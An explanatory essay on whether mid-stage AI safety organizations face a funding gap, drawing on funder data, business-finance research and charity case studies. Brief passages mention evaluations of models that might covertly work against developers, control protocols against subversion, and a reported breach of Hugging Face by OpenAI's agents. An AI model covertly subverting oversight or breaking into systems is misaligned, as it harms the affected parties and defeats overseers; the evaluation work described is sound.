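# The mid-stage funding gap for AI safety organizations

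## How AI safety organizations are funded, and what a gap in the middle would mean

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including harm from systems that their developers can no longer control. Organizations outside the AI companies do much of this work, and they depend on donations. Those who believe there is a mid-stage funding gap claim that such organizations, once past their first grants but still small by the standards of the largest foundations, find it harder to raise money than smaller or larger organizations of similar quality. If they are right, useful organizations close for a reason that has little to do with their work. Otherwise, the closures are due to unrelated bad luck or funders' ordinary judgments of quality, and a new fund for mid-stage organizations would mostly pay for projects that other funders had good reason to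 turn down.

### What the organizations do and why they live on grants

Some AI safety organizations independently test AI companies' models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside evaluators that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Other organizations do research, collect data, advise governments or train people. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gives examples from its grantees in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025): Redwood Research develops safety protocols meant to hold even if a model tries to subvert them, Epoch AI publishes data on trends in AI, and MATS pairs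 early-career researchers with mentors.

Little AI safety work has a paying customer. Everyone benefits from knowing that a model is dangerous, so nobody in particular pays to find out. AI companies could pay, but it is awkward for them to fund the people checking them. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports an interview in which Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." He added that governments move more slowly than philanthropy and that state AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Redwood, for example, relies on philanthropic money, including a $36.6 million grant that Coefficient awarded in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises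 investigating the breach with two METR researchers. One exception to the reliance on philanthropy is Theorem, which builds tools for verifying AI-written code. It began as a research nonprofit and is now a startup with investors.

### How a grant-funded organization works

The most useful grant is general support, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, including salaries and rent. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of funders, reports that in 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) argues for unrestricted grants in another field. The Foundation gave them to 163 community nonprofits so that they could decide for themselves which AI tools to try, if any.

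A restricted grant pays only for a named project, so an organization with several of them can have plenty of money in the bank and still struggle to pay its accountant. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI projects, capped overhead at 10 percent in its latest funding call. Under that cap, a $100,000 grant would leave at most $10,000 for overhead such as rent and accounting.

Runway is the number of months an organization can operate on the money it has. An imaginary group that spends $1.2 million a year and has $900,000 in the bank has nine months of runway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the older funders in the field, closed its 2026 main round on April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30. If the group had applied on the last day, it would have had less than four months of runway left when it learned the result. The fund also makes quicker interim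 grants, which ease the wait for some applicants. The group's director would have to look for the next grant long before the present one ran out. That means following funders' deadlines, which several people running AI safety projects find a pain, according to Bryce Robertson (2026) in *New AI safety funding newsletter*.

The funder then decides whether to renew its support, which determines whether the organization grows, stays as it is or closes. Renewal can go very well. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI over three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it in the previous four.

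Relying on one funder is risky, and many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. Coefficient notes that this creates an implicit match, in which a dollar from another donor unlocks about a dollar from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money. But a group that needs $1 million and will take no more than half of it from Good Ventures loses the whole million if it cannot find the other $500,000.

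A funder's funding bar is the expected value per dollar below which it declines a proposal. A funder with bar *b* accepts a proposal of expected value *v* and cost *c* when *v/c* ≥ *b*. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this rule, which is that each additional dollar should do about as much good in any of its funds, and if it doesn't, money should move to wherever it does more. The rule doesn't depend on the size of the request, so it treats requests for $1 million and $10 million the same if their expected value per dollar is the same. A gap in the middle must therefore have a cause outside the rule. One possible cause is limited staff time, which Coefficient Giving calls the main limit on its impact.

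Coefficient expects to keep declining good proposals in favour of its most important bets, so a refusal does not mean that a proposal was bad. There are also some requests a donor is unwilling to support, whatever their merit. In October 2025 Coefficient gave the example of conservative groups working on AI policy. It also said it could typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant in AI safety. That estimate comes from an appeal for new donors, so it deserves some caution.

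### The funders in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the yearly totals in Manifund's bulletin as of November 1, 2026. Where a funder works on several causes, the compiler tried to count only its AI safety funding.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | Funder backed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B | Funder's statement |
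| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Compiler's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | Funder's upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | UK nonprofit that pools donors' money | No figure | $100M | Plan in a job posting |
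| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint funding round launched in 2026 | $0 | $45M | Funder's expectation, first round only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent needs | about $15M (estimate) | $40M | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Compiler's estimate |
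| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes fast grants | $0 | $11M | Projection from grants to November 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | No figure | about $10M | Compiler's estimate |
| Manifund | Open platform for public proposals | $6M | $8M | Projection from donations to November 1 |
| Transformative AI Fund (Long-Term Future Fund until August 2026) | Fund for small, early grants | $1.2M | $4M | Roughly what the old fund had left |

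The columns add up to about $566 million and $1.85 billion, but neither sum is a reliable total for the field. Two funders have no figure for 2025, and some money appears in more than one row. For example, when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants from its own budget, both may count the same dollars. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, put around $2 million into the first Lightcone round, and that round's $45 million also includes this money.

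The forecasts have also changed a great deal within a few months. In July 2026 the *ai safety funder bulletin*, whose compiler admitted to having known little about the funding landscape beforehand, forecast around $20 million from the first Lightcone round. It also forecast about $350 million from Longview for the year, by doubling a half-year rise in Longview's published total from $89 million to $266 million. The November figure for Longview is $200 million. AISTOF's 2026 giving is also uncertain, since Manifund's grants database puts it at $25 million and the bulletin at $40 million.

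Coefficient's row matters most because it makes up more than half of the expected total. Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. The compiler got $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists. One of the lists covers global catastrophic risks in general, and the two omit some large AI grants. The two figures therefore measure different things, and $351 million is the safer one for AI safety in the narrow sense. In September 2026, Coefficient reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to the same work this year, including $352 million in August alone. As late as March, its CEO had warned in a letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

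Even this figure is hard to reconcile with Berger's, reported by TNW in September, which put Coefficient's giving for 2026 at $2 billion across all causes, with about half going to global health. Together, the two figures leave almost nothing for biosecurity, which had already received more than $150 million. Perhaps Coefficient counts a multi-year commitment in full when it signs and Berger was counting money as it goes out, but neither source makes this clear.

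The OpenAI Foundation's row needs more discounting. Its zero for 2025 covers only AI safety; the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits that year, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The firmest number for 2026 comes from Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's "AI resilience" program. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. He uses "resilience" to cover engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of models. As of November 1, the Foundation had not published a list of these grants or offered a way to apply for AI safety money.

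There are fewer independent donors than rows in the table. Moskovitz funds Coefficient, supplies $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round, and joined the first Lightcone round. Tallinn supplies the rest of the $63 million and part of the money in that Lightcone round. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimates that Tuna and Moskovitz had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025 and had roughly $21 billion left between his fortune and their foundation.

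More money seems likely to follow. Otis Reid (2026) wrote on November 30, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, that Coefficient and Good Ventures are accelerating their giving overall. But a larger total may not help mid-stage organizations. Three of Coefficient's 2026 commitments, to Redwood, Epoch AI and a new research organization called Resolution, total about $298 million. The same sum would fund 149 organizations with annual budgets of $2 million for a year.

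### What counts as mid-stage

A mid-stage organization here means one that is past its first grants, usually two to five years old, with a budget of roughly $300,000 to $2 million a year. If each staff member costs $150,000 in total, that budget supports two to thirteen people. The lower limit is $300,000 because small funds make few grants above that size; the Transformative AI Fund rarely gives more. The upper limit comes from Project Tailwind, Coefficient's September 2026 call for founders of new organizations, which defines "seed" funding as $2 million to $20 million and anything less as "pre-seed".

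These limits are a convention, so a finding that disappeared when the lower limit moved to $500,000 would be weak. The limits also apply to both budgets and grants, although a budget covers one year and a grant may cover several. For example, a $2 million grant over two years supports an organization in the middle of the range.

### What would make a gap systematic

A funding gap in the middle would mean that mid-size requests fare worse than smaller and larger ones of similar quality, at least partly because of their size, and that this pattern recurs across funders and years.

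A mid-stage funding gap means that mid-sized requests are less likely to be funded than both small and large requests of the same quality. The comparison with large requests matters because, if the chance of funding simply falls as requests grow, the largest requests are the least likely to be funded and the middle has no special problem. Holding quality constant is hard because outsiders rarely see how a funder scored the proposals it turned down.

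Even if the comparison came out as claimed, selection could explain it. An organization that funders admire may grow through the middle range in a year or two, while one that they doubt stays there and keeps applying, so the middle would hold a disproportionate share of weaker applicants at any given time. Showing that size is the cause would require a reason tied to size, such as a fund whose largest grant is smaller than the request, or a foundation that turns down an $800,000 proposal because investigating it would take as long as investigating one for $8 million. If a funder would have rejected the same proposal for a different sum, size was not the reason for the rejection.

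Evidence of a gap needs to recur across years and funders, because otherwise the troubles of a single fund could explain it. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Applicants it rejected in 2025 faced a shrinking fund, whatever amount they requested. Shared donors also make it harder to count refusals across funders, since refusals from three funds that rely on the same donor may reflect one opinion.

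One failed fundraiser by an organization such as Apart Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, does not prove there is a gap, because it meets none of the conditions. It offers no comparison with requests of other sizes, it seldom comes with a reason (Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals), and it is a single event. Most requests also fail at sizes where nobody alleges a gap. Grantmaking.ai, a small program under Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications in 2026, with an average grant of about $30,000, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. At that rate, an applicant who made ten independent attempts would more likely than not fail every time.

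Manifund marks only six of the thirteen funders as open to general applications, and those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. Coefficient runs some open calls but finds most of its grants through its own research. An organization can therefore run out of money without most of the field's funders having considered it.

To settle the question, we would need a funder's complete record of accepted and declined requests, with the amounts and reviewers' scores. Most public grant lists include only the accepted requests. Manifund is a partial exception because its proposals are public from the start, but its grants stop at $500,000, well below the top of the range.

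## The valley of death, the pioneer gap and the missing middle in business finance

Economists were arguing about funding gaps in business long before anyone claimed there was one in AI safety. The "valley of death" is the period between first funding and large-scale funding in which projects fail for lack of money. The "pioneer gap" is a shortage of money for enterprises testing a new model that serves the poor, before investors will enter. The "missing middle" is a shortage of medium-sized firms, or of finance for them. Each gap has a different proposed cause, and the evidence varies a great deal in quality. For one US grant program, a researcher obtained a ranked list of winning and losing applicants, a kind of data that AI safety lacks.

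### The valley of death

The valley is the low part of a new firm's cash curve. Take an imaginary firm that is developing a battery:

| Year | Spending | Sales | Cash flow for the year | Cumulative cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.2M | $0 | −$0.2M | −$0.2M |
| 2 | $0.5M | $0 | −$0.5M | −$0.7M |
| 3 | $1.2M | $0 | −$1.2M | −$1.9M |
| 4 | $1.5M | $0.7M | −$0.8M | −$2.7M |
| 5 | $1.8M | $1.8M | $0 | −$2.7M |
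| 6 | $2.2M | $3.2M | +$1.0M | −$1.7M |
| 7 | $2.8M | $4.8M | +$2.0M | +$0.3M |

The firm becomes profitable only if it first raises $2.7 million. An initial $700,000 from one backer funds it for two years, after which it must raise another $2 million with a prototype but no customers.

*Between Invention and Innovation* (Branscomb and Auerswald, 2002) studies this stretch, which can take up to a decade, and attributes investors' reluctance mainly to a lack of information. Nobody yet knows whether the battery will work at a reasonable price or who will buy it, and few people can judge both the chemistry and the market. The inventor knows more than the investor, who is therefore wary of overpaying, but proving the idea's value may mean giving the secret away. An investor who waits can look at real costs and customers. Even a battery that works may not repay its backers, since competitors or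 powerful customers can capture much of the value.

Hans Severiens, founder of the Band of Angels, a group of individual investors, gave another reason at one of the study's workshops. A normal venture fund had once managed perhaps $50 million, and some had grown to ten times that size without hiring many more people. Fifty to seventy investments spread the risk well enough, so a bigger fund makes bigger investments rather than more of them. If a fund makes fifty investments, growing from $50 million to $500 million raises the average investment from $1 million to $10 million.

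Entrepreneurs consistently told researchers that they had trouble raising between $200,000 and $2 million, which is close to the mid-stage range used here, although $2 million bought much more in 2002 than it does now. Yet venture funds had more than $70 billion that they had not invested, and several were returning some of it to their own investors. Jeff Sohl, who studied individual investors at the University of New Hampshire, thought the problem was an "information gap", because investors had capital but could not find enough good proposals. However, he was speaking in early 2001, a year in which venture investment fell to $37 billion from over $100 billion in 2000.

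Branscomb and Auerswald concede that they did not test whether a funding gap exists. A test would require data on the supply of early-stage money and the demand for it, and an estimate of each project's benefit to society. Even their estimate of the supply, measured as US spending on early-stage technology development in 1998, ranges from $5 billion to $37 billion depending on the definition. Much of their other evidence comes from workshops and interviews with people in the business, and a federal program that funded early-stage technology paid for the study. They also preferred the image of a "Darwinian Sea", in which many ideas compete and only some survive, to that of a valley of death. The choice matters because competition is supposed to eliminate some projects, so a project's failure is not necessarily the loss it would be if a good project ran out of money.

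Murphy and Edwards (2003), in *Bridging the Valley of Death*, traced the problem in clean energy to a failed handover from public to private funders. The US Department of Energy paid for new technology but regarded bringing it to market as a job for private investors, while venture capitalists preferred to wait for solid first sales. Neither side thought it was responsible for the time in between, when the firms' need for cash was growing fastest. Murphy, who worked at a national energy laboratory, and Edwards, a venture capitalist, had also seen founders become very good at winning government money but remain badly prepared for customers. They thought some of these founders failed to raise money because their firms were not yet offering what investors wanted.

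### What the Energy Department's grants changed

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, came much closer to a test. She studied the department's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which gives research grants to small firms in two phases. In 2013 a phase 1 grant was up to $150,000 for about nine months of proof-of-concept work. Firms that made progress could apply for a phase 2 grant of up to $1 million over two years, for larger or later-stage demonstrations. The government took no share in the firms.

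Howell compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly lost. Department officials ranked the applicants in each competition, about 11 on average, without knowing how many would receive money. A separate office then set the number of awards, which averaged 1.7. A firm ranked second could therefore win in one competition and lose in another for reasons unrelated to its quality, which made the choice between firms near the cut-off almost random. If the firms that narrowly lost could easily have found the money elsewhere, losing should have made little difference.

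In an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), Howell estimated that a phase 1 award nearly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 percent to 19 percent. The effect was stronger for firms that had more difficulty raising money. She found it unlikely that the awards helped by signaling a firm's quality to investors, so the more likely explanation is the work that the money paid for. A later review by the National Academies called her evidence of the program's benefits for innovation striking.

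Her follow-up report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019), used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. It gives these effects:

| Outcome | Phase 1 grant (up to $150,000) | Phase 2 grant (up to $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by citations | +250%, from an average of 12 | +100%, from an average of 20 |
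| Employees | +19% | No significant effect |
| Payroll | +29% | No significant effect |
| Revenue | +15% | No significant effect |
| Average wages | +11% | No significant effect |

On these averages, phase 1 added about 30 citation-weighted patents for $150,000 and phase 2 added about 20 for $1 million, so phase 1 produced roughly ten times as many per dollar. The first grant also did more for young firms than for established ones. The effect of another award on a firm's patents fell by 20 percent for each award the firm had already won.

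The phase 2 results are less reliable. Too few firms applied in each competition for Howell to use the cut-off, so she compared average winners with average losers. If the winners were better firms to begin with, this method exaggerates the benefit of the grant, so the lack of any visible effect on growth is harder to dismiss. But firms that had already raised venture capital after phase 1 may not have bothered to apply for phase 2, and in that case the comparison is weak evidence of what $1 million would do for the most promising firms.

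These findings fit the mid-stage claim poorly. The phase 2 grant, worth up to $500,000 a year, is the one that resembles a mid-stage grant, and it had the weaker effect. The clear evidence of a shortage is for the first $150,000. However, the study covers small energy companies and looks only at what happened to the applicants. Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that the department's awards also stimulate complementary innovation at other firms, a benefit that a comparison of winning and losing applicants would miss.

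### The pioneer gap

The phrase "pioneer gap" comes from *From Blueprint to Scale*, a report on businesses in Africa and India that serve poor customers or buy from poor producers. Koh, Karamchandani and Katz (2012) drew on research into more than 700 such businesses by the consulting firm Monitor Group, and on ten years of experience at Acumen, a fund that invests in companies of this kind. Katz, announcing the report in NextBillion's *Monitor and Acumen Research Highlights Why Impact Investing Needs Philanthropy*, added that they had interviewed more than 60 experts.

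The businesses were supposed to attract impact investors, who want a social benefit as well as a financial return. Koh and colleagues found that, despite the excitement about impact investing, few of these investors would put money in at an early stage. The first firm to try a new model also bears costs that later ones avoid. Suppose a company spends three years learning how to sell solar lamps to villagers on credit, including what they can afford, how to collect payments and how to reach the villages. A second company can copy what it learned for very little money. Much of the profit from the market the pioneer created then goes to other firms, so a purely financial investor has reason to let another firm go first.

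The proposed remedy was for philanthropists to pay, through grants, for a business to get from its "blueprint" to a validated model, after which investors would take over. Donors are well suited to this because they don't mind if competitors copy the result. But the money may have to last a long time. *Editor's Choice May 2014* (2014), a review of Monitor's sequel, recalls a ten-year timeline from inception to scale, based on 40 businesses in another program. The sequel advised funders to be prepared for even longer than a decade or two.

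Monitor's 2012 report has a serious limit as evidence. *From Blueprint to Scale* acknowledges that it examined the needs of businesses and not the constraints on grantmakers and investors. It could therefore show that founders wanted early money and seldom got it, but not how many of the refusals were mistakes. Acumen also had a stake in the conclusion, as a fund working in the market that the report encouraged donors to support.

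### The missing middle

The missing middle is the claim that poor countries have few medium-sized firms relative to small and large ones, and its usual explanation has little to do with investors. *The Missing Middle, Revisited* (Tybout, 2014) describes a common version. Small firms in poor countries can escape taxes and regulation because officials do not notice them. Very productive firms grow large because their profits outweigh the cost of complying. A medium-sized firm is big enough to be noticed but too small to earn large profits. Owners therefore keep their firms small unless they can make them very big.

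Hsieh and Olken (2014), in *The Missing "Missing Middle"*, checked the claim against data on manufacturing firms in India, Indonesia and Mexico, including informal firms. They reasoned that a missing middle should produce two peaks in the distribution of firm sizes, one for small firms and one for large firms, with a dip between them. They found no dip. The share of firms at each size fell smoothly as size increased, with many small firms and few medium-sized or large ones.

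Tybout replied that this was the wrong test, because the middle can be too thin even without a second peak among large firms. He instead compared the actual distribution with the one that an undistorted economy would have. His benchmark was a Pareto distribution, which fits firm sizes well in many studies. In this distribution, the share of firms with no more than *x* workers is 1 − *x*<sup>−*k*</sup>, where a higher *k* means that more firms are small. The share of all workers employed in firms with at least *a* but fewer than *b* workers is then *a*<sup>1−*k*</sup> − *b*<sup>1−*k*</sup>.

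For India in 2011, Tybout's best fit was *k* = 1.39. Firms with 10 to 49 workers should then employ 10<sup>−0.39</sup> − 50<sup>−0.39</sup> of the workforce, or about 19 percent. They actually employed 8.4 percentage points less, about 11 percent. His results for four countries, in percentage points above or below the benchmark, were:

| Country and year | Fewer than 10 workers | 10–49 workers | 50 or more workers |
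|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2011 | +7.3 | −8.4 | +1.1 |
| Indonesia, 2006 | +6.1 | −8.5 | +2.4 |
| Mexico, 2006 | +0.5 | −3.0 | +2.6 |
| United States, 2006 | −0.1 | +13.4 | −13.1 |

When Tybout redefined the middle as firms with 50 to 200 workers, India's shortfall shrank to 2.9 points. China, also a low-income country in his data, had a middle 15.4 points larger than the benchmark. These results depend on the Pareto curve being the right comparison, which Tybout admits is a restrictive assumption. He also thinks that finding the causes would take detailed work on each country.

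I think Tybout has the better definition, but Hsieh and Olken's finding is the more useful warning. Large grants are always rarer than small ones, so it is not unusual for a list to have fewer grants of $1 million than of $50,000. To show that there are too few mid-sized grants, one has to say how many there should be. Even a convincing shortfall would not show that lack of money was the cause, since the shortfall in India may well reflect owners who chose not to grow.

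### Why attrition does not prove a gap

Most new ventures never reach the next stage of funding, but this does not prove that there is a funding gap. In Howell's data, 81 percent of the firms that won a first-phase grant did not go on to raise venture capital. Murphy and Edwards repeat an estimate from 2001 that 90 percent of new ventures without venture capital fail within three years. But venture capitalists try to avoid firms that are going to fail, so many of those firms might have failed even with the money.

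Investors also plan for some firms to drop out. Rogers Novak, a venture capitalist at one of Branscomb and Auerswald's workshops, described investing a little money, watching whether the company made progress and funding the next stage only after a proof of concept. Investors use the first stage to learn whether the idea works, and often find that it doesn't.

Suppose 100 startups receive seed funding and 20 of them raise another round. Investors may have found all 20 startups that had a promising product, or there may have been 40 and investors missed half. The survival rate is 20 percent in both cases, but only the second involves a funding gap. Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If seed investors back another 100 startups, all of them weak, the rate falls to 10 percent even though later investors are no more cautious. The same could happen in AI safety if a growing supply of small,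 fast grants produced more projects looking for a second grant. Howell's comparison is persuasive because she looked at similar firms with and without the money, whereas a survival rate alone includes no such comparison.

### How grants differ from investment

The battery firm's cash curve eventually turns upward because customers start to pay. Most AI safety organizations have no sales, so their curves keep falling. A nonprofit that spends $1.2 million a year has used $6 million in donations after five years and $12 million after ten, however good its work is. For such an organization, crossing the valley means finding donors who will keep funding it. A one-time bridge grant makes sense if such a donor is likely to appear, but otherwise it postpones the closure.

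An early investor also owns part of the company. If a fund puts $500,000 into each of ten startups, loses its money on nine and sells its stake in the tenth for $10 million, it has doubled its money and can start again. A donor who makes ten grants of the same size has spent $5 million, and the one grantee that succeeds repays nothing and probably wants a larger grant next year. A small investor can therefore grow from the returns on good choices, while good choices help a small grantmaker grow only if donors respond to its record by giving it more.

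Investors avoid some useful projects because others would capture the benefits, but donors have no such reason to refuse, since they don't seek a financial return. The Energy Department took no share in the firms it supported, and its first-phase grants still had large effects. So one of the main causes of underinvestment in business should be weaker among donors, which is some reason not to expect the same gap in philanthropy.

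Nonprofits also have no share price. A startup that investors consider too expensive can offer them a larger share for the same money, and other investors can see from the price of each round what somebody was willing to pay. A nonprofit can ask for less money, but would then be able to do less. Other funders may learn that it received $800,000, but not whether the donor thought it was a bargain or barely worth funding. Without prices, each new funder has to do more of the assessment itself. Prices don't give investors all the information they need, though, since the investors Branscomb and Auerswald studied had them and still held back.

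In venture finance, each investor also has a financial reason to inspect the previous investor's successes. Venture capitalists look for companies that individual investors have already funded, because they profit by later selling those companies to larger firms or on the stock market. Companies still often fail to find the next investor, as happened in clean energy. In Howell's study, a $150,000 grant could double a firm's chance of raising venture capital because there were venture capitalists to approach. For most AI safety nonprofits, the next funder is another donor, who loses no money by ignoring them.

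## The same problem among charities

In November 2010, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *After “extraordinary and unorthodox” comes the valley of death* that philanthropy has its own valley of death. An anonymous donor had just advertised for a risky, neglected project that would attract other money after a first grant. Karnofsky saw little unorthodox in this request, because the Gates Foundation already had a $100 million program for unconventional ideas in global health, and most of the major funders he had spoken to wanted to discover something new. He therefore expected to find the neglected opportunities later, between proof of concept and large-scale rollout.

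Karnofsky explained the gap by what funders get out of a grant. A foundation that backs an untested idea can take credit for spotting it, and governments sometimes adopt programs with a long enough record. A program between those two stages is still risky, and somebody else has already discovered it. Some funders even told him it was a drawback if a charity needed no help designing its program.

His example was VillageReach, a nonprofit that tries to get medical supplies to rural clinics in Africa more reliably. Between 2002 and 2007 it ran a pilot in Cabo Delgado, a province of Mozambique, with early money from the Gates and Skoll foundations and a World Bank award. Vaccination rates rose, and VillageReach wanted to extend the system to the rest of the country, but large foundations declined to pay for it. Some said they preferred establishing models to rolling them out, a reason based on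 the project's stage rather than its quality.

A reader, James Edward Dillard, asked whether any data supported the argument. Karnofsky replied that he had none beyond the post, and that his other facts came from private conversations that funders would not let him share. The public evidence was therefore one charity and his report of what funders had told him.

### What became of VillageReach

VillageReach did get money for its rollout. It was GiveWell's top-rated charity from July 2009 to November 2011, and GiveWell donors gave it more than $2 million in that period. GiveWell then withdrew the top ranking because VillageReach had no short-term use for more money. VillageReach still had to raise about $1 million from new sources, but GiveWell estimated that it would not need the money until 2014 and 2015.

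The rollout went badly anyway. In March 2012 GiveWell called progress discouraging and expected the project to be much less cost-effective than it had originally thought. By then VillageReach had made significant changes to its plan and budget.

GiveWell also lost confidence in the pilot. *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* (2012) explains that GiveWell's first review had relied on a drop in the number of clinics running out of vaccines, and on VillageReach's report that other nonprofits had done little on immunization in the area. When GiveWell re-examined the data, it found that vaccination had also risen a great deal in neighbouring Niassa province, where VillageReach had not run the pilot. Foreign governments had started paying into common funds for Mozambique's health ministry around 2000, and both provinces may have spent more of that money on vaccination than others did. GiveWell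 could not find out whether they had.

Another test came when VillageReach left in 2007 and its delivery system stopped. If the system had raised vaccination rates, they should then have fallen. In VillageReach's own surveys, 88 percent of one-year-olds had received all their vaccinations in 2008 and 89 percent in 2010, which suggests that the system mattered little. But a national survey found that coverage in Cabo Delgado was substantially lower in 2011 than in 2008, while it had risen in Niassa. VillageReach's country director pointed out that Cabo Delgado had gained 20 health centres after the pilot, which could have kept rates up without the delivery system.

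GiveWell decided it could not be confident the pilot had caused the original rise. It now thought the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, had been a better choice even when it recommended VillageReach. It still praised VillageReach's openness and called the pilot evaluation the best self-evaluation it had seen from a nonprofit. GiveWell considered recommending more money so that VillageReach could keep experimenting, but never did.

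The case is weaker evidence of a funding gap than it looked in 2010. The foundations may have refused for a poor reason, but a careful reviewer could have justified refusing. The case also shows why projects at this stage are hard to judge. GiveWell found the pilot convincing in 2009 but not three years later, after its staff had spent far more time on the data.

### A new charity's first five years

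Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that helps founders start about ten charities a year, puts figures on the problem. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* describes a charity that needs $150,000 in its first year, $250,000 in its second and $400,000 in its third. It estimates that an average charity needs about $2 million over years two to five. That leaves $1.35 million for the last two years, which fits growth of about 40 percent a year:

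| Year | Budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | Charity Entrepreneurship's example |
| 2 | $250,000 | Charity Entrepreneurship's example |
| 3 | $400,000 | Charity Entrepreneurship's example |
| 4 | about $560,000 | Calculated from the $2 million total |
| 5 | about $790,000 | Calculated from the $2 million total |

The charity has to raise about 13 times as much in the four years after its launch as it did in its first year. Charity Entrepreneurship says new projects can usually find initial funding, but charities between two and five years old have much more trouble raising money.

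GiveWell is one of the largest sources of money for cost-effective global health charities, but it does not give its top recommendation to an organization that can use only $1 million a year. The charity in the table still spends only $790,000 in year five. *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps*, an essay that draws on work with Charity Entrepreneurship's charities, puts GiveWell's usual threshold higher, at around $10 million a year. If the charity kept growing by 40 percent a year, its budget would not reach $10 million until year 13. It might be able to use more than its current budget, but it would have to grow almost thirteenfold from year five to use $10 million.

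Some small charities can still get money from GiveWell despite the size requirement. GiveWell has made incubation grants to young organizations that might become top charities, including Fortify Health, which adds nutrients to wheat flour. A charity on the path in the table might get such a grant, but only if GiveWell thought it might eventually become very large.

One of the two cases Charity Entrepreneurship offers in support is D-Prize, which gives new organizations $20,000 and has consistently found that they struggle most in the mid-stage years. But an organization that has spent its $20,000 may next be looking for $150,000, which Charity Entrepreneurship calls seed funding and considers easy enough to raise. D-Prize's experience may therefore point to a shortage at much smaller amounts than $300,000 to $2 million. Founders Pledge's *Seed funding nonprofits* uses another definition,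 counting most organizations with budgets under $500,000 as early-stage, which would include years two and three in the table.

The other case is mental health, where Charity Entrepreneurship had promising ideas and enough people who wanted to found charities. It expected its own network of donors to pay for the first year but doubted that anyone would pay for the next few. In response, it helped start a group of mental health donors, but it remained worried. Its worry was a forecast about charities that mostly did not exist yet, so it cannot show how many good ones failed to find money.

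Charity Entrepreneurship believes that the same donors consider both new and mid-stage charities, and that they can easily cover the new ones because these need so little. It does not blame donors' taste for novelty. Its figures show how this could happen. Ten new charities a year cost $1.5 million in their first year. If all of them survived, the 40 charities in years two to five would eventually need about $20 million a year. A group of donors with $5 million a year could pay for every new charity and still meet less than a fifth of the older ones' needs, even if it liked both equally.

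That $20 million is more than a careful donor would want to spend. Charity Entrepreneurship reports that the top 20 percent of its founders typically account for most of the impact, and $4 million a year would fund a fifth of the charities for the same four years. Charity Entrepreneurship also has an interest here because its charities need the money, although it uses the shortage to argue against starting more incubators.

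Karnofsky's explanation and Charity Entrepreneurship's call for different remedies. If Karnofsky is right that foundations avoid rollouts because they bring no prestige, giving the same foundations more money will do little for mid-stage charities. More money from the same donors would help if, as Charity Entrepreneurship suggests, the donors run out of money.

### Mapping gaps by cause and size

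*We need more nuance regarding funding gaps* argues that a charity's size can affect its chances of finding money as much as its cause does. Even if global health is well funded, for example, a good charity in the field may struggle to raise money. The essay is about effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, but its argument applies to any field with funders of different sizes. It proposes a map with causes on one axis and sizes of organization on the other.

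The figures in the following table are invented. Each entry gives the money available and the amount that good organizations could use:

| | Small organizations | Mid-sized organizations | Large organizations | Whole cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | $5M of $5M | $5M of $20M | $400M of $400M | $410M of $425M (96%) |
| Animal welfare | $3M of $4M | $9M of $12M | $18M of $24M | $30M of $40M (75%) |

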